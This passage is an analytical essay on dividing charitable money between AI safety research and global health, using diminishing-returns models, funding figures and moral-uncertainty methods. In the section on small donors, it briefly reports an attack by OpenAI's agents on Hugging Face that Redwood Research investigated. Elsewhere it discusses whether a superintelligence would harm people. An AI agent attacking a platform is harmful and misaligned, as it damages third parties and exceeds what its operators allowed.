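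In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord observed that humanity spends more on ice cream every year than on ensuring that its own technologies don't destroy it. He suggested increasing the spending at least a hundredfold, to about 0.1 percent of world product, with 1 percent as a possible longer-term target. The comparison shows how little people have thought about the matter. But people buy ice cream because each dollar reliably brings something they enjoy, so the comparison doesn't show what a hundred times as much safety spending would achieve.

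Hauke Hillebrandt proposed an international agreement under which countries would spend 1 percent of GDP on reducing global risks, modelled on the 0.7 percent target for foreign aid and NATO's 2 percent target for defence. He explains in *List of current research projects* that such a target would stop countries from relying on one another to pay. Because the budget would be a share of GDP, it would also grow automatically if a new technology made the world richer and more dangerous. But most rich countries have never met the aid target. Like Ord, Hillebrandt would also divide the money among all global risks, leaving much less than 1 percent for AI.

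*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) mentions several other proposals, which would set aside a share of what AI companies spend. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and the AI Futures Project wants minimum shares of computing power for safety research. If companies spent $150 billion a year on AI research, a third would be $50 billion, as much as the yearly spending in the doubling example above. A share of research budgets would usefully rise and fall with the activity that creates the danger, but companies can call almost any work safety research, since making a model more reliable also makes it sell better. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligence over four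 years, but it disbanded the team responsible within a year.

Gan also asks who would lose the computing power. He models a company that gives 50 percent of it to making AI more capable, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety, and that reaches its most advanced system in 18 months. Taking more for safety from customers worsens their service but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but everyone waits longer for the finished system. Which choice sacrifices less depends mostly on whether customers could use the freed machines once the research ends. If they could, delay sacrifices a lot and the computing power should come from customers; otherwise, some should come from capability research too. In one leading company's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. With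 a share that large, taking computing power from capability research sacrifices less in either case.

In Gan's scenario, customers give up about two months' worth of services over the 18 months, mostly early on, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower. He presents these figures as results of assumed risks, not as estimates. They also depend on how fast extra computing produces useful safety knowledge, which has not been measured and which also determines the answer in Jones's model.

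### When the best share is zero

People who think even modest sums are excessive can argue in the same terms. The first dollar is worth spending only if the risk it removes, multiplied by the value of the lives at stake, exceeds a dollar. At $10 million per life, $1 billion has to save at least 100 Americans in expectation, which means lowering the chance of everyone dying by at least 1 in 3.4 million. To match bed nets, it has to lower that chance by 1 in 41,000, as calculated earlier.

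| Chance of everyone dying | Part of it that $1 billion must remove to pass the American government's test | Part of it that $1 billion must remove to match bed nets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 410 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 41 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 340 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 34 | more than all of it |

A low estimate of the danger isn't enough to justify spending nothing under the government's test. A sceptic who puts it at 0.01 percent, far below the median superforecaster, still has to believe that $1 billion of research would remove less than 1 part in 340 of the danger. That belief is reasonable, because early research may remove nothing if the dangerous systems work differently from today's. And if safety work adds at least as much danger by speeding up AI as it removes, the best share to spend is zero at any level of risk. The best argument against even small sums is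 therefore that nobody knows how to spend them usefully. That argument has weakened as researchers have developed methods that companies use, but it still applies fully to the hundredth billion dollars.

Some economists also doubt that a superintelligence would want to harm people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work like Jones's for taking the harm for granted and ignoring the machine's incentives. Gans argues that an AI would kill us only if it felt threatened, and that we won't threaten something so useful. But people shut down useful machines that misbehave, and a machine could harm us in pursuit of some goal without feeling threatened. His argument also leaves out people who use AI as a weapon, a danger he takes seriously.

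The higher standard applies to charity, because donors choose between AI research and bed nets with every dollar they give. A commenter on the post by Impatient_Longtermist pointed out that GiveWell's recommended charities save lives for about $5,000 each, some 2,000 times less than the official American figure of $10 million, so the same money would save far more people through global health. The reply was that Jones wanted to persuade policymakers, who count their own citizens and routinely use the $10 million figure. Both points are right, since the American government doesn't weigh AI research against bed nets each time it drafts a safety rule, and it already spends millions of dollars per life on roads and clean air.

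### Who could pay

Individual Americans gave $394 billion to all causes in 2025. One percent of American GDP is $310 billion, nearly four-fifths of that, so donors couldn't supply it without abandoning most churches, universities and hospitals. Even 0.16 percent of GDP would take an eighth of their giving. As with Critch's 1 percent, the money would have to come from governments and companies.

Companies have little reason to do so alone. As Jones told Gilson, each laboratory can reason that the others will race ahead whatever it does, so it may as well race too. He has suggested taxing the specialised chips that AI companies buy and spending the proceeds on safety research. The tax would fall on the firms that create the danger and slow them slightly, but a government that collected $310 billion from it in the first year would have great trouble finding enough good research to fund.

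## What the next donation achieves in each field

Donors usually fund the best projects they know of first, so the next donation pays for something further down the list, and how far down depends on how much others have given. The fifth premise, that a marginal donation does more good in AI research than in proven interventions, can therefore be true one year and false the next, even if nobody changes their mind about the danger from AI.

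### A model of diminishing returns

Suppose the benefit from a field grows with the logarithm of its yearly funding *M*, so that each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good:

benefit = *w* × ln(*M*)

The weight *w* represents how much good doubling a field's funding does. If *M* is the field's current funding, the next dollar adds *w* ÷ *M*, which halves whenever the funding doubles.

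Suppose global health has a weight of 1 and receives $5 billion a year, while AI safety has a weight of 0.2 and receives $0.5 billion. The next dollar is then worth 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 in health and 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 in AI safety. It is worth twice as much in AI safety because doubling that field's funding does a fifth as much good for a tenth of the money. If AI safety's funding rose to $1 billion a year, its next dollar would be worth 0.2, the same as in health.

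These numbers are illustrative. The weight for AI safety combines the chance of catastrophe, the share of that risk that research can remove, and the value of the lives at stake. People disagree about each of these by a factor of ten or more. The table varies this weight and leaves health unchanged.

| Weight of AI safety | Next dollar compared with health, at $0.5 billion | At $1 billion | At $1.8 billion |
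|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 times | 0.1 times | 0.06 times |
| 0.2 | 2 times | equal | 0.6 times |
| 2 | 20 times | 10 times | 6 times |

If funding for AI safety rises from $0.5 billion to $1.8 billion, as roughly seems to be happening between 2025 and 2026, only donors whose weight lies between 0.1 and 0.36 have a reason to switch to health. Donors below that range already preferred health, and those above it still prefer safety. Someone who thinks safety work brings the danger closer would use a negative weight and would have no reason to fund it, however little funding it had.

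The model also treats each field as a single pot of money. If broad study of the routes to transformative AI had a weight of only 0.02 but received just $50 million, its next dollar would still be worth 0.4, even if the next dollar for the rest of the field were worth less than the next dollar for health. A donor who wants to pay for broad study should therefore ask how much money it already gets, which may be a very small part of the total for AI safety.

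### How much money each field gets

Coefficient Giving is the largest donor to AI safety. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed as much as in all of 2025. These commitments cover technical safety research, security and building up the field, and the recipients will spend some of the money later. For example, Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, will receive $68 million over three.

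The 2024 figure is higher than the worldwide total of just over $100 million that Impatient_Longtermist reported, so the two counts must be based on different definitions of the field.

Other donors are expanding too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy people on their giving, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and was on course for about $350 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, may give around $250 million for work on AI risks, including cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Together with smaller funders, donors gave about $0.5 billion in 2025 and may commit about $1.8 billion in 2026. The 2026 total is partly guesswork, because it includes targets that funders may miss and may count twice some money that passes through two funders.

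Governments spend much less. The British AI Security Institute, probably the best funded of its kind, advertised a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. There is no reliable total for companies, because they can label so much of their work as safety research and because a company with 200 safety researchers may spend more on their computers than on their salaries.

The media researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field, adds up grants over many years instead. Techdirt's *2023*, an article on what she called that year's "AI panic", put the total since 2014 at half a billion dollars. By November 2025 it was more than $1 billion, according to Fortune (2025), which reported that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had used her work to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. In October 2026 she put the total at nearly $3 billion. That figure includes projections,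 so it overstates what has been spent, but it is a plausible total for past and planned grants, despite her hostility to the field. Comparing it with a single year of health spending would make AI safety look several times better funded than it is.

Global health gets far more money, though less than it used to. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated in 2025 that international health aid would fall from about $50 billion in 2024 to $39 billion in 2025. This includes money from governments, development banks and foundations, but not what poor countries spend on their own health services. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, put American cuts to foreign aid of all kinds at roughly $40 billion a year.

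Only a small part of health aid goes through people who choose programmes the way GiveWell does. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants in 2025 and forecasts about $1 billion for 2026. The model's $5 billion lies between GiveWell's budget and the $39 billion total for health aid. A donor who uses the larger total must also change the weight to reflect the good done by every programme it pays for.

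### The price of the next life saved

Berger has suggested that the cost of saving a life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 as donors use up the cheapest options. Donors first fund campaigns in places where many children die of malaria and few sleep under nets. Later money has to go to places where nets prevent fewer deaths, or to other programmes that do less per dollar. In the logarithmic model, the cost of a unit of benefit rises in proportion to a field's funding, so tripling the funding would triple the cost.

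Some of this rise has already happened. GiveWell scores grants as multiples of a benchmark and sets its funding threshold at the score above which it expects to be able to fund everything. In 2026 it lowered the threshold from 8 to 6, which it thinks may allow about $90 million of grants this year that it would otherwise have turned down. Its Nigerian net campaign scored 15 and saved a life for about $4,300. A programme with the same mix of benefits would save a life for about $8,100 if it scored 8, and for about $10,800 if it scored 6.

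Coefficient Giving has gone further. Its standard for health grants used to require each dollar to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) halves that to $1,000, or one year of healthy life for $100. On GiveWell's scale the new standard is about 4.5, which means about $14,300 per life for a programme like the Nigerian one. A programme whose only benefit was saving young children's lives would have to save each one for about $7,700. Berger's $15,000 is therefore close to what his own organisation will now pay for its least effective health grants.

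Most of GiveWell's grants are much better than its threshold, and the average life it saves still costs far less than $10,800. But that average doesn't show what another $10,000 would achieve. If GiveWell funds everything above its threshold, the donation will in effect pay for a programme near 6, even if the donor earmarks it for nets. At $10,800 per life, $1 billion of AI research has to lower the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 89,000 to match health, rather than the 1 in 41,000 implied by $5,000 per life.

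The price has so far risen more slowly than the logarithmic model predicts. GiveWell's funding is growing about 2.4-fold in a year, which should have cut its threshold by more than half, but the threshold fell by only a quarter. This is partly because GiveWell has doubled its research team in two years, from 38 people to 79, and the team has found programmes that GiveWell didn't know about. Foreign aid cuts also reopened gaps that governments used to fill, and about $50 million of GiveWell's grants in the first half of 2026 went directly to filling them. The forum post *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?* quotes Gates, in May 2025, as saying that his foundation normally saved lives for $2,000 or $3,000 each but was now doing it for less, "given the problems that are out there".

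Health donors are also very unlikely to run out of ways to help. More than four million children under five die each year in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and GiveWell calculates that seven in eight of them would live if death rates fell to those of rich countries. Saving those children at $15,000 each would cost about $57 billion a year. The true cost would be higher, because many of them need hospitals and clean water as well as cheap preventive medicine.

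### Does AI safety have a similar curve?

AI safety must also have diminishing returns, because the best projects get money first, but nobody can measure how fast those returns fall. A health grantmaker can rank programmes by deaths averted per dollar and see where the money runs out. AI safety has no such unit, and Campos and Schiff note in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the dangers may appear only in the future, which limits useful feedback on which strategies work. Coefficient Giving's announcement of its AI grants accordingly gives amounts and examples but no standard comparable to $100 per year of healthy life.

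A donor can still build a hypothetical curve from the earlier example, in which the chance of everyone dying is 1 percent and each doubling of total spending removes a hundredth of that original risk. Each doubling then saves 820,000 people worldwide in expectation. If spending so far is $3 billion, the next doubling costs another $3 billion, or about $3,700 per life, and the one after that costs $6 billion, or about $7,300 per life. On these assumptions, AI safety beats GiveWell's threshold now but would stop doing so within a few years at the present rate of spending. If the chance of everyone dying is instead 0.1 percent, the next doubling costs about $37,000 per life, and health is the better buy today.

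Once the best health and poverty projects are funded, a donor can still give to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households and could usefully hand out billions of dollars. A donor who has run out of good AI safety projects has no equivalent fallback, and her next dollar may raise salaries, pay for research nobody will use, or help a company build more capable models.

### Promises and payments

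Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. An Associated Press report published by WFTV put the company's value at a record $1.5 trillion. Many of its shareholders have promised to give away much of their wealth, and some have been interested in effective charity for years.

| Source of money | Amount | Position in late November 2026 |
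|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion | Pledge to give away 80% of their shares, not legally binding |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $75 billion | Planned |
| Anthropic's employees | $11 billion to $60 billion, by different estimates | Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | about $220 billion in OpenAI shares, at the May valuation | Has pledged to give away $1 billion in 2026 |
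| Coefficient Giving, for AI safety | over $1 billion | On track to commit it in 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving, for GiveWell's recommendations | $1 billion | Committed for 2026 |

The first four rows show wealth, and the last two show grants being made, which are far smaller. Fortune's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (2026) reported the foundation's promise in March. By the summer, the foundation had announced about $130 million in grants, less than a thousandth of what it owned.

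The best-known estimate of future giving from AI wealth is in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, an essay by Ransohoff (2026), an executive at the payments company Stripe. In May she counted about $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees. She assumed that they would want to spend 10 percent of the total each year, or $37 billion. If the companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15 percent, the figure would be around $100 billion a year. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, from the development research institute CGD, gives a range of $50 billion to $100 billion. Americans give about $600 billion a year to all causes, so even $37 billion would be a 6 percent increase.

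Ransohoff calls these figures "target" spending and says actual spending could be much lower. Anthropic's value has since risen by two-thirds, but the founders' pledge is worth only about a quarter more than she estimated, apparently because they own a smaller share of the company than she assumed. Estimates for employees vary more. The inflow model *AI safety philanthropic capital* assigns them $10.9 billion on a conservative assumption, compared with Ransohoff's $60 billion, and does not expect the big jump in spendable money until 2028.

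The 10 percent rate may be the weakest part of the estimate. In his conversation with Berger, the political theorist Rob Reich said that wealthy people's giving had stayed at about 1 to 1.5 percent a year through earlier waves of new fortunes. At 1 percent, $370 billion produces $3.7 billion a year. Reich's main worry was the donor-advised fund, an account that gives its owner an immediate tax deduction and lets her choose the charities later. Private foundations must pay out 5 percent of their assets a year, but donor-advised funds have no minimum. The firms that run these funds usually earn fees on the money they hold, so they have no financial reason to distribute it quickly (Fortune, 2026).

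Berger was less troubled because he thought donor-advised funds paid out around 20 percent a year on average and that 10 percent was not a crazy assumption for the new donors. Reich accepted averages of this size but pointed out that some accounts can still pay out nothing for decades. He also said Ransohoff's estimate might be too low, since people who expect AI to end scarcity within ten or twenty years should want to spend their money before then. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, Hughes-Smith (2026) would not rely on Ransohoff's numbers because of the poor record of the Giving Pledge, under which billionaires promise to give away most of their fortunes.

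Not all the money will go to AI safety or bed nets. The American treasury secretary said after the listing that at least one Anthropic founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. About half the expected wealth belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which also funds medical research and community projects.

If a tenth of $37 billion went to each field, health funding in the model would rise from $5 billion to $8.7 billion, and AI safety funding from $1.8 billion to $5.5 billion. With the original weights, the next dollar would then do about three times as much good in health. A windfall shared equally erodes the smaller field's advantage faster, so a donor who expects one should be less willing to treat AI safety as neglected in three years, whatever she thinks now.

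### Too few people

Donations can arrive faster than anyone can use them. Hazell (2026) guessed in March, in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, that 30 to 60 people worldwide made grants in AI safety. If that number hasn't grown, each has to place $30 million to $60 million in 2026. GiveWell's 79 researchers will place about $13 million each, mostly in programmes much easier to assess.

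The shortage is not new. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in an online discussion that a lack of grantmakers had hurt its work. But he added that when the staff looked for projects they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready for funding. Coefficient Giving still calls staff time its main constraint, and now says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

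It has responded by making larger grants more quickly. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the main investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute on AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Speed makes sense if transformative AI is a few years away, but each decision gets less scrutiny, and later results in this field seldom show that a decision was bad.

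Some of the new money may move researchers between employers without adding to their number. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports a new organisation called Resolution under Geoffrey Irving, who had been chief scientist of the British AI Security Institute. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that such government institutes have had a hard time keeping staff. If donors double the pay of someone who would have done the same research anyway, they spend more on AI safety without getting more research. The money does more if it attracts people who were working to make AI more capable at companies, or people from other fields. Tsimerman's institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and as many as 100 by September.

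Health charities have a milder version of the problem. They too need staff, suppliers and the cooperation of ministries, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) asks whether there will be enough fundable plans and leaders to carry them out. GiveDirectly has spent months working on the obstacles to its growth. For example, recipients need mobile phones to receive the money, so it has built up a supply of phones at about $15 each. Planning can overcome obstacles like this, but it takes longer to train someone who can judge whether a method for supervising superhuman AI is sound.

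### What a small donor can still fund

If a donor gives $10,000 to a project that Coefficient Giving would have paid for anyway, her gift saves Coefficient Giving money, and achieves whatever that money achieves elsewhere. She may add more by funding work that large funders can't or don't support.

The blog Astral Codex Ten said in September 2026 that big donors were covering most of the obvious work on AI safety. It named partisan organisations, especially political candidates, as the exceptions, because they can't accept some kinds of institutional money. A few thousand dollars may matter to a local campaign, but such gifts are far from proven interventions. A candidate who wins may achieve nothing on AI, and if one party adopts the subject, the other may turn against it.

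Donors can also fund very small projects. A grantmaker with $40 million to place can't spend a week on a request for $8,000, but a donor who knows the applicant may be able to judge it in an evening. Donors who don't know any applicants can give to a fund that makes small grants, though they are then trusting someone else's judgement about research that is hard to evaluate.

Small donors can also fund organisations that are financially independent of AI companies. Much of the expected money comes from people who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, and organisations that depend on it may hesitate to criticise those companies or to campaign for a pause that would reduce their value. Redwood Research helped to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, observes that Coefficient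 Giving's money helped make that investigation possible, and that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value. A thousand donors each giving $10,000 a year would supply $10 million a year that doesn't depend on these shareholders, enough for a watchdog of perhaps 30 people.

In health, the $1 billion from Coefficient Giving covers most of what GiveWell expects to grant in 2026, so some supporters have suggested that other donors could support younger health charities this year and return to GiveWell later. But with more money, GiveWell would lower its threshold again and fund more programmes, and it says that needs still far exceed the funds it expects. Coefficient Giving thinks the news should not affect how donors choose between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving's other health work, because it tries to keep the last dollar equally useful in both.

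### Giving now or later

Suppose it costs $5,000 to save a life now and will cost $15,000 in five years because the new donors have arrived. A donor who gives $10,000 today saves two people. If she invests it at 7 percent a year, she will have about $14,000, not quite enough to save one. Waiting saves more lives only if her investments grow faster than the cost of saving a life, here almost 25 percent a year. If the new donors never arrive and the cost stays at $5,000, the same investment will save nearly three people.

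Coefficient Giving is betting on the first case, and its main reason for spending faster is that it expects other funders to arrive. It wants to fund the cheapest opportunities before others compete for them, and to give charities time to hire and plan so that they can use larger sums later. It describes the $1 billion as a "one-off surge", so charities that use the money to expand are relying on other donors to continue. Another reason is that transformative AI, if it goes well, could make the world so much richer that people need less charity. Coefficient Giving also reported in December 2025 that the assets of Good Ventures, its main funder, had grown by about half since the end of 2023.

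The case for giving to AI safety soon is stronger if the danger is near. Money that arrives after the critical systems are running may achieve nothing, and organisations need time to hire and train staff. But the field is already struggling to absorb the money it has, so part of this year's donations may do less than the same sum would in 2028. Donors who wait can also see the problem more clearly, as Ord argued.

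A donor who thinks AI safety is important but overfunded in the short run could save her money until the field has more people, but by then the windfall may have made her contribution trivial. Her best chance of making a difference may be to help train those people now, though many of the large funders are trying to do the same.

### What a fall in AI shares would do

Coefficient Giving says that much of the future money depends on "extremely volatile assets" and may never appear. In the inflow model, nearly all of it comes from two events, the sales of shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, which are likely to go well or badly together. If AI shares fell by 70 percent, Ransohoff's $370 billion would become $111 billion, and 10 percent of that each year would be $11 billion. That is still far more than either GiveWell or the AI safety funders grant today, though donors who had just lost most of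 their fortunes might not keep giving at the same rate.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the foundation Sam Bankman-Fried had funded with its profits shut down within days, leaving some charities without grants they were counting on. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal research charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Since then, however, funding for both AI safety and global health has come to depend more on the value of AI companies. Tuna and Moskovitz, who provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, were early investors in Anthropic and have moved their stake into a non-profit.

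A crash in AI shares would hurt the two fields in different ways. If the shares fell because progress had stalled, the danger would probably be further off, so AI safety would need less money just as it lost its donors. Malaria would kill as many children as before. Someone who plans to give to AI safety therefore has some reason to hold AI shares, because they will be worth most if AI advances quickly. A donor to health instead has reason to sell them early or give them away now.

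The donor whose savings don't depend on AI would matter most after a crash. If funding for AI safety fell back to $0.5 billion while health kept its $5 billion, the next dollar would again do twice as much good in AI safety as in health, using the old weight of 0.2. But if she also halved her estimate of the danger, as in the earlier example of a bursting bubble, the weight would fall to 0.1 and the next dollar would do equal good in either field. Health would then be the better choice if its donors had also lost money.

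## How donors divide money between the two

A donor may think the chance of an AI catastrophe could be anywhere from well below 1 percent to 10 percent, and have little idea how much research can reduce it. Bed nets do far more good per dollar than AI research at the low end of this range, and far less at the high end. She can give all her money to the option she guesses is better, or divide it between the two. Most of the largest funder's reasons for dividing its money don't apply to a donor with $10,000.

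### Worldview diversification

Karnofsky explained in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) why Open Philanthropy put large sums behind several "worldviews" at once. Each worldview is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. A donor may prefer bed nets to AI research because she thinks the danger from AI is small, because she gives weight only to people alive today, or because she distrusts calculations built on guesses. More evidence about AI might change the first belief, but it wouldn't settle the other two.

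Karnofsky began with the case against dividing the money. Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but a foundation doesn't go bankrupt if all its grants fail, so Open Philanthropy aimed to maximise expected good. If one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the others, a funder who reasons this way should back it even if it has only a 1 percent chance of being right.

His main reply was that returns diminish as funding grows. He guessed that giving ten times as much to a field such as AI risk would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and $10 million does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. If ten times the money does twice the good, spending $100 million on the best produces 10 units, while spending $10 million on each produces 14.

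With the same falling returns, however, an equal division does more good only if the best worldview is less than nine times as good as the rest. If it is 1,000 times as good, backing it alone produces 2,000 units of good, while an equal division produces 1,009. In both examples, a donor who wanted only to do the most good would divide the money unequally, so that the last dollar given to each worldview did the same good. If returns fall smoothly, the best worldview would get 53 percent of the money in the first example and more than 99.9 percent in the second.

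Karnofsky accepted that the argument works only for worldviews of roughly similar expected value, and he tended to think the plausible ones were "in the same ballpark". Anyone who takes the 10²⁴ future people seriously will disagree that the values are so close, and diminishing returns will make almost no difference to how they divide their money.

His second argument doesn't require comparing worldviews on one scale. If people with different values made an agreement before knowing who would be rich, they might decide that whoever got a fortune would spend part of it on the others' causes, until returns fell sharply. On Karnofsky's figures, the rich person would give up at most half of what she could have done for her own cause, while the others would gain a great deal. One can object that worldviews aren't people, so no one is treated unfairly when a worldview gets no money. But other people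 do hold these views, and a funder with billions of dollars has far more influence over the world than they do.

Karnofsky also gave practical reasons for dividing the money. A funder with experienced staff in several fields can switch quickly if it changes its mind. It can also learn something about its own judgement from causes where results appear within a few years, whereas its AI grants may never provide that feedback.

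He did not recommend the approach to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year. A $10,000 gift is too small to lower the returns in either field, so diminishing returns are no reason for this donor to split it.

### How Open Philanthropy set the shares

In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for grants. It expected to put at least half into improving the long-term future and about 10 percent into "straightforward charity", mostly GiveWell's recommendations.

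The shares depended partly on how plausible each worldview seemed and how much good its best projects would do if it were right. Open Philanthropy also considered bargains that supporters of different worldviews might have struck in advance. For example, they might have agreed to give more to the long-term bucket if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing within a century proved to be above one level, and more to the near-term bucket if it was below another. Staff would compare their preferred shares, but the main funders, Tuna and Moskovitz, would decide.

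The 10 percent for straightforward charity came from intuition. Karnofsky thought someone like him who knew less about AI would distrust a funder that gave almost nothing to obvious ways of helping the poor. Other board members worried more about deceiving themselves if they funded only ambitious, speculative work. For 2017, this reasoning led to a recommendation of $75 million for GiveWell's top charities.

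Another reason Open Philanthropy kept separate buckets is that averaging moral views can give contradictory answers. Suppose a donor gives equal weight to two views. On the first, a dollar spent on nets does 100 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI research, and on the second, research does 100 times as much good as nets. If she sets the value of a dollar spent on nets at 1, research is worth about 50 on average. If she instead sets the value of research at 1, nets are worth about 50, even though her beliefs haven't changed. When the two views differ only about facts, she can avoid the problem by counting lives saved, but that doesn't help when they differ about whose lives count.

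### A parliament of three views

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested handling moral uncertainty by imagining a parliament. Each view gets delegates in proportion to how plausible it seems, and the delegates bargain over what to do.

Suppose a family has $1 million to give away and takes three views seriously. The table shows how much good a dollar does under each view, where a dollar spent on bed nets always counts as 1. The numbers are invented, and in this example each extra dollar does as much good as the one before it.

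| View | Weight | Bed nets | Technical safety research | Campaign to pause AI | Broad study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts only measured results | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expects technical research to work | 30% | 1 | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Expects only a pause to work | 20% | 1 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Weighted average | | 1 | 30 | 4 | 24 |

The family's decision depends on how it combines the views.

| Method | Bed nets | Technical safety research | Campaign to pause AI | Broad study |
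|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the most plausible view | $1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise expected value | 0 | $1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Give each view its own budget | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | 0 |
| Let the views bargain | $500,000 | 0 | 0 | $500,000 |

The bargain works because the last two groups of delegates both do better by pooling their money. Those who favour technical research would get 30 million units of good, by their own standard, from spending $300,000 on it, but 35 million from spending the joint $500,000 on broad study. Those who favour a pause would get 7.5 million units instead of 4 million. Broad study gets half the money because it would be useful on both views about how to make AI safe, even though it is nobody's first choice and doesn't have the highest expected value.

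If the family maximises expected value, it ignores the half of its opinion that favours nets. It would make the same choice if it gave the first view 65 percent of the weight and the second only 15, because a dollar of technical research would still be worth 15 on average. Separate budgets change gradually as the weights change, but they limit how much the family can do if the second view is right. Someone who fears fanaticism will see this limit as an advantage, while someone who wants to maximise expected value will see it as a waste.

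In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research group, published an online version of the parliament with 19 hypothetical projects. To represent effective altruists, its staff used the movement's 2019 survey, in which about 67 percent of respondents identified most with utilitarian consequentialism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. The staff then compared nine projects. Following the most popular view favoured work on global catastrophes, while maximising the weighted average across views sent the money to AI and shrimp welfare. Separate budgets for each view, and bargaining between views, spread the money most widely.

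A donor can use the tool to see how much the results depend on the method, but not to learn which method is right. She also can't use it as an independent check on her intuitions about the projects, because the staff chose default values that ranked the projects in ways that seemed sensible. When they made one project against existential threats ten times as valuable, it went from doing poorly to doing well under two of the methods.

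### When a donor dislikes risk

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* begins with a choice between a 99 percent chance of saving 10 people and a 1 percent chance of saving 1,200. The second option saves more people on average, 12 versus 9.9, but many people would choose the first.

Donors can dislike risk in different ways. One may especially want to avoid giving money that achieves nothing or does harm. Another may especially want to avoid the worst states of the world, such as extinction, whoever prevents them. A third may distrust any bet whose probabilities are uncertain.

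Work on existential risk remained very attractive for a donor who most wants to avoid the worst states of the world. Assuming its effects lasted at least 10,000 years, it did 5 to 100 times as much good per dollar as the next-best options. Assuming they lasted 100 to 1,000 years, its value was comparable to that of campaigns to free hens from cages.

Wanting to make a difference had the opposite effect and counted against existential risk projects. A small amount of this attitude made the riskier project worse than doing nothing, and a moderate amount did the same to the safer one. A donor maximising the expected number of lives saved would give up saving 10 people for certain for a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000. In one of the models, a donor who required at least a 3 percent chance would fund none of the existential risk projects.

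One simple formula that fits her choice raises the probability of success to the power of 1.31 before multiplying it by the number of lives. This divides the value of a $1 billion programme with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success by about 35, and the value of a $10,000 donation with a 1 in 10 billion chance by more than 1,000. So donors may each refuse to fund a programme that they would fund together, as they may with a fixed threshold for small chances. This is a good reason to use such a rule cautiously, though it doesn't help a donor who thinks the 1 in 100,000 estimate is too high.

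The hen campaigns did well under almost every attitude to risk and averted more than ten times as much suffering as the Against Malaria Foundation. That result depends on how much weight a donor gives to hens, but it shows that malaria nets are not the only alternative to AI research.

Rethink Priorities (2023) called an early version of its cross-cause model inadequate for definitive comparisons. By May 2026 it was confident enough in a newer model to start a fund that uses it to divide donations. The model in Rethink Priorities (2026) covers eight attitudes to risk and up to nine ways of combining moral views. It also estimates how quickly returns fall as each fund receives more money. Those funds include GiveWell's All Grants Fund and Longview's Frontier AI Fund. A short quiz called the Donor Compass shows donors how their assumptions change the split.

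Two donors who disagree can use the model to see which of their answers lead them to divide their money differently. But it measures work on catastrophes only in years of life saved, so it doesn't count the value of preventing a cruel and permanent government. It also leaves out political giving, because American law bars charities like Rethink Priorities from funding it.

Rethink Priorities argues that giving everything to one cause requires extremely high confidence in one's moral and factual judgements. But a small donor who wants to maximise expected value needs only a best guess about where the next $10,000 does more good. Donors who pool their money through the fund have a reason to divide it, because the fund bases its split on a budget of $200 million, which is large enough to lower returns.

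### What the large funders do

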